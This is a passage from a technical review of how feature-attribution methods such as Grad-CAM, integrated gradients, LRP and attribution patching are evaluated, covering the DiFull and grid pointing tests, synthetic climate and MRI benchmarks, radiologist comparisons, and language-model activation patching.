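Suppose a disease affects the left lung in half of a set of X-rays and the right lung in the other half. Method A always marks the diseased lung, and method B always marks the healthy one. The average per-image score is perfect for A and zero for B, but their pooled maps are identical, with half the attribution on each lung. A pooled map can therefore be correct for a class even if every per-image map in it is wrong.

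### Cutting connections inside the network

In BlockMNIST, the known answer came from the design of the images. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) instead changed the network so that parts of the image could not affect the score. It extended tests from *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022).

Their starting point was an existing test, the grid pointing game. It places four photographs in a 2 by 2 grid and computes a map for the class of one of them. The score is the share of positive attribution that falls in the right cell:

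L = positive attribution in the cell / positive attribution in the whole grid

A perfect map scores 1 and an even map scores 0.25. Rao and colleagues used only photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence, so that each one would be strong evidence for its own class. But if two of them show dogs of different breeds, the second dog may still raise the network's score for the first dog's breed. A faithful map would then mark both dogs and score below 1.

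Their stricter test, DiFull, passes each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and gives each cell its own classification head. Nothing outside a cell can influence that cell's score, so any attribution outside it is definitely wrong. They also put photographs of the same class in the top left and bottom right cells, to catch methods that highlight a class's features whether or not the network uses them. They computed 2,000 maps per method for each test, mainly on VGG19 and ResNet152.

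Plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients scored almost perfectly on DiFull. This is weak evidence for them, because the derivative with respect to a disconnected pixel is exactly zero, so these methods could hardly fail. The test doesn't show whether they mark the right pixels within the cell. In the grid pointing game, where all four photographs stay connected, their positive attributions were nearly as likely to fall outside the right cell as inside it.

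Grad-CAM did well in the grid pointing game, but on DiFull it marked both copies of the repeated class. This happens because it averages the gradients over positions to get one weight per channel, which is also why it can highlight a strip of the image the network can't use. If both photographs activate the same channels equally, half the attribution goes to the one that has no effect on the score. Layer-CAM, a variant without this averaging, avoided the error.

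RISE also did poorly. It covers the image with random masks and gives each pixel the average score from the runs in which that pixel was visible. Suppose the score is 0.8 when the right cell is visible and 0.2 when it is hidden, and each cell is visible half the time, independently of the others. The right cell then gets 0.8 and each of the three disconnected cells gets 0.5, so the right cell's share is only 0.8/2.3, or 35%, and using more masks would not change this.

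### Average maps of the grids

Rao and colleagues also pooled the maps, which most tests of this kind don't do. They took the maps for the class in the top left cell, sorted them by localisation score and averaged them within six groups, from the best 2% to the worst 2%. The average shows how much attribution goes to the wrong cells, because the correct cell is always in the same place even though the photographs are not aligned.

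On DiFull, Grad-CAM's average maps were bright in the top left and the bottom right. Averaging didn't remove the error because it fell in the same place every time. RISE's averages were good for about half the maps and noisy for the rest. Most methods performed consistently over a wide range of images but differed sharply in the best and worst groups. A single average would have hidden these differences.

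Because the groups come from sorting by score, even random maps would look better in the best group than in the worst. The averages also mix many classes, so they test an attribution method but don't describe what the network uses for any one class.

Blurring the finished maps improved some methods considerably. To see why, suppose the contributions alternate between 3 and −2 in the correct cell and between 2 and −3 in the other three. The score counts only positive values, so the correct cell's share is 3/(3 + 2 + 2 + 2), or 33%. Blurring replaces the alternating values with their averages, 0.5 in the correct cell and −0.5 in the others, which raises the share to 100%. If the alternation varied from image to image, a signed average over images would have the same effect, but averaging only the positive parts would leave the share at 33%.

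On VGG19, integrated gradients with a blur kernel of 257 pixels localised better than Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer. The kernel is wider than each 224-pixel photograph, so the blurred map can identify the right cell but not the details within it. Blurring also helped gradient times input on VGG19, but not on ResNet18 or on a VGG19 with batch normalisation. Rao and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation centres the values around zero, scrambling the signs of the contributions and moving the information about direction into the biases, which gradient times input leaves out.

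They found that Grad-CAM usually does better largely because it has an easier task, explaining only the part of the network after the last convolutional layer. Integrated gradients and gradient times input localised about as well as Grad-CAM when applied at that layer. LRP localised well at every depth in their main configuration, but its results depended heavily on how much extra weight the backward rule gave to positive contributions. LRP maps also depend on how the network is written, so a suitable rewrite of the network could make LRP assign relevance to the disconnected photographs.

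### Contributions known from a formula

DiFull shows which regions cannot matter, but not how much each of the others contributes. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, created artificial climate data in which every contribution is known. They drew a million maps of sea surface temperature, each with 458 grid points, from a Gaussian distribution with the correlations found in real observations. They then calculated one output for each map:

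F(x) = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C₄₅₈(x₄₅₈)

Each C is a line with several bends and randomly chosen slopes, and it is zero at the seasonal average temperature. Because the terms are added together, point i contributes exactly Cᵢ(xᵢ) relative to average temperatures. Mamalakis and colleagues trained a fully connected network on 900,000 of the maps and kept the other 100,000 to test both the network and the attribution methods.

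This design tests contributions rather than sensitivities. Suppose C rises by 3 per degree up to x = 1 and then falls by 1 per degree. At x = 2, the contribution is 2, but the derivative is −1 and gradient times input is −2.

With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients is exact for every formula of this kind, because the derivative for each input depends on that input alone. The benchmark therefore can't reveal the problems integrated gradients has when inputs interact and the choice of path matters. A plain gradient can get a low score on this benchmark even if it measures sensitivity exactly.

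The network may also learn a formula that differs from the true one. Mamalakis and colleagues used a million samples to make the network nearly perfect, but acknowledge that some discrepancy will always remain. When inputs are correlated, this discrepancy can affect the attributions more than the predictions. If the true output is x₁, and x₂ has a correlation of 0.99 with x₁, a network that computes (x₁ + x₂)/2 explains 99.5% of the variance. A faithful map of that network would give half the weight to x₂, which the true formula ignores.

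A later benchmark, in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, uses a convolutional network and images of circular and square frames. Compared with a blank image, pixels on circular frames count for one class and pixels on square frames count against it. The network classified just over 99% of the test images correctly. Both benchmarks provide the correct attribution for each sample, so they test single maps. Pooling the maps of the frame images by position might reveal little, because a pixel that lies on circles as often as on squares has a true signed average of zero.

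Oliveira, Wilming and colleagues (2024) came closer to medical practice in *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification*. They planted artificial lesions of regular or irregular shape in real brain scans and trained networks to tell the two kinds apart. Attribution methods applied to the same network varied widely in how well they located the lesions, even on correctly classified scans. How well they located lesions also depended on the pre-training task and the number of pre-trained layers. This study also tested maps for individual scans, and its results suggest that a method that works on one network may do worse on another with a different training history.

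### Artefacts the user does not suspect

An auditor usually doesn't know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained some networks on images, including hand X-rays, in which an artefact such as a small tag or a blurred background appeared with one class, and others on clean images for comparison.

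A user who knows about the artefact can check whether the map marks it on images that contain it. A user who doesn't know may have only ordinary images, so Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues also checked whether maps of ordinary images differed between the affected network and the clean one. To check for false alarms, they added the artefact to images and looked at whether the clean network's maps marked it.

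The methods were ineffective when the user didn't know about the artefact, especially when it was hard to see, as with blur. Attribution maps could also make a network appear to rely on an artefact when it didn't. These results are more relevant to auditing than those from a test in which the researcher already knows where to look, but they concern the maps of individual images, not the average map of a class.

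Pooling might help reveal an artefact that always appears in the same place, because a signed average would reduce the noise that hides it in single maps. Pooling would help much less with blur, which has no fixed position, and it would preserve a false alarm that appears in every map.

### Agreement with earlier studies and radiologists

For real medical images, researchers often use outside knowledge as the answer to test against. In *Deep Neural Network Heatmaps Capture Alzheimer's Disease Patterns Reported in a Large Meta-analysis of Neuroimaging Studies*, for example, Wang, Honnorat and colleagues (2023) trained convolutional networks to distinguish brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from those of healthy people. They then compared pooled heat maps from LRP, integrated gradients and Guided Grad-CAM with a map from a meta-analysis of 77 studies of local brain volume.

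Maps from all three methods overlapped with the meta-analysis more than the pattern from a linear classifier did, and those from integrated gradients overlapped most. The meta-analysis was independent of the scans used for training, so the agreement can't come from shared participants. This is good evidence that pooled maps can recover known effects of a disease.

The overlap with the meta-analysis is weaker evidence that the maps are faithful to the networks. Subtracting the average healthy scan from the average patient scan should also show where the disease shrinks the brain, without using a network. A map that mostly reflects such differences in the images could therefore agree with the meta-analysis whatever the network relies on. Guided Grad-CAM gives reason to suspect this, because it overlapped well but did poorly in tests that randomised the network's weights. If a network relied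 on suppressor variables, a faithful gradient map could also highlight regions that the disease doesn't affect, which would lower its overlap.

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) compared saliency maps with radiologists' outlines in *Benchmarking Saliency Methods for Chest X-ray Interpretation*. They tested seven saliency methods on ten conditions and had a separate group of radiologists mark the same images as a human benchmark. They scored each image's map separately and averaged the scores for each condition, so the results don't show how well a pooled map of a condition would perform.

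Grad-CAM generally located the conditions best, but all seven methods did significantly worse than the radiologists. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for small conditions and those with complicated shapes. Some of this gap could come from the coarseness of Grad-CAM's maps. If each cell of the map covers 16 by 16 pixels, a nodule of 20 by 20 pixels inside a marked block of three by three cells fills only 17% of that block. An enlarged heart of 100 by 100 pixels inside a block of seven by seven cells fills 80%, so the overlap is much lower for the nodule even though both are marked in the right place.

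Grad-CAM also located conditions better when the network was more confident. We would expect this if the network recognised the disease itself, but there could be other explanations. For example, a severe case may be easier to classify and to outline because the affected area is larger.

Like a localisation score, agreement with a radiologist's outline can't establish that an attribution is faithful, because the outline shows where the disease is and the network may rely on something else. In the table, the network relies either on a lesion or on a hospital's label in the corner of the X-ray.

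| The network relies on | The map marks | Agrees with the radiologist | Faithful to the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | Lesion | Yes | Yes |
| Lesion | Label | No | No |
| Label | Lesion | Yes | No |
| Label | Label | No | Yes |

The third case is the most dangerous, because the map reassures the doctor about a network that uses the label. Covering the label and running the network again would test this more directly.

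### The missing test of a class map

No published test seems to pool an image classifier's input gradients for a class pixel by pixel and compare the result with a class-level answer known in advance. The closest tests, such as the zebra experiment with a watermark, appear in papers that propose the pooling methods being tested, but those methods combine values over named segments or concepts.

The artificial climate data could support such a test because the inputs are Gaussian and the formula is known. A researcher could calculate the correct average for each pooling rule and measure how close a trained network's pooled map comes to it. The correct average depends on the rule, as these three possible local functions show for a standard normal input x and a baseline of zero.

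| Local function | Mean derivative | Mean magnitude of derivative | Mean contribution | Mean magnitude of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Absolute value of x | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| ReLU(x) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The function x has the steadiest effect of the three, but its mean contribution is zero because temperatures above and below the average cancel. A signed average of perfect integrated gradients maps would therefore show nothing for this input. The signed average of the derivatives instead loses the absolute value of x. Both averages are correct, so a test of pooled maps would have to specify both the pooling rule and the attribution method.

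The mean contribution also depends on which samples are pooled. If the output were simply x, the mean contribution would be 0 over all samples but 0.80 if only samples with a positive output were pooled. A class is a selection of this kind, so a test on all samples would not show how well the method describes one class.

### Averages checked by swapping activations

Researchers who study language models can compare averaged gradient estimates with averaged interventions. In activation patching, they run a model on two prompts, such as one about Barcelona and one about Beijing. They then copy the activation of one internal component from the second run into the first and measure the change in the model's score for the original answer. Attribution patching estimates that change without making the swap:

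(a′ − a) · ∂S/∂a

Here a and a′ are the component's activations on the two prompts, and S is the score on the first prompt. One backward pass gives an estimate for every component, while activation patching requires a separate run for each.

Estimated effects can agree poorly with measured ones. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports an R² of 0.27 between the two for connections between components. In *RelP* (2025), Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues used 100 prompt pairs in which the model had to identify who receives an object. For the outputs of GPT-2 Large's MLP layers, which process each word position separately, the correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.006. Replacing the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) raised it to 0.956.

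Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found that attribution patching missed some important components but was still the most efficient way to find them among the methods they compared. One cause of the misses was saturation in the attention mechanism, which they corrected by recalculating the attention weights before applying the gradient. The other was cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. If these are 1 and −0.9, the total is 0.1, and overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% reduces the estimated total to 0.01. Their remedy was to block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the magnitudes of the resulting estimates.

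Averaging over prompts reduced the need for this second remedy, because the cancellation varied from prompt to prompt. Kramár and colleagues compared only rankings, so their results don't show how accurate the estimated effect sizes were.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that the average error in the estimated effects of the five most important components was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects across 14 combinations of model and task. They added a term for the curvature of the score, ½δᵀHδ, where δ is the activation change and H is the matrix of second derivatives. On one GPT-2 task, this one-step correction reduced the error from 18.1% to 12.0%, and splitting the change into five steps reduced it to 3.0%. On the same task with a Pythia model, the one-step correction increased the error from 22.3% to 47.5%, while five steps reduced it to 18.0%.

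Some errors recur across prompts, so averaging doesn't remove them. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) measured components' true effects on a few prompts, averaged each component's error, and added that average to the component's average estimate on new prompts. This reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79% on a fact-recall task, but in one model it increased the error by 52% on a task of working out who receives an object. They attribute the increase to selection bias, because they had measured components mainly on prompts where the estimated effect was large.
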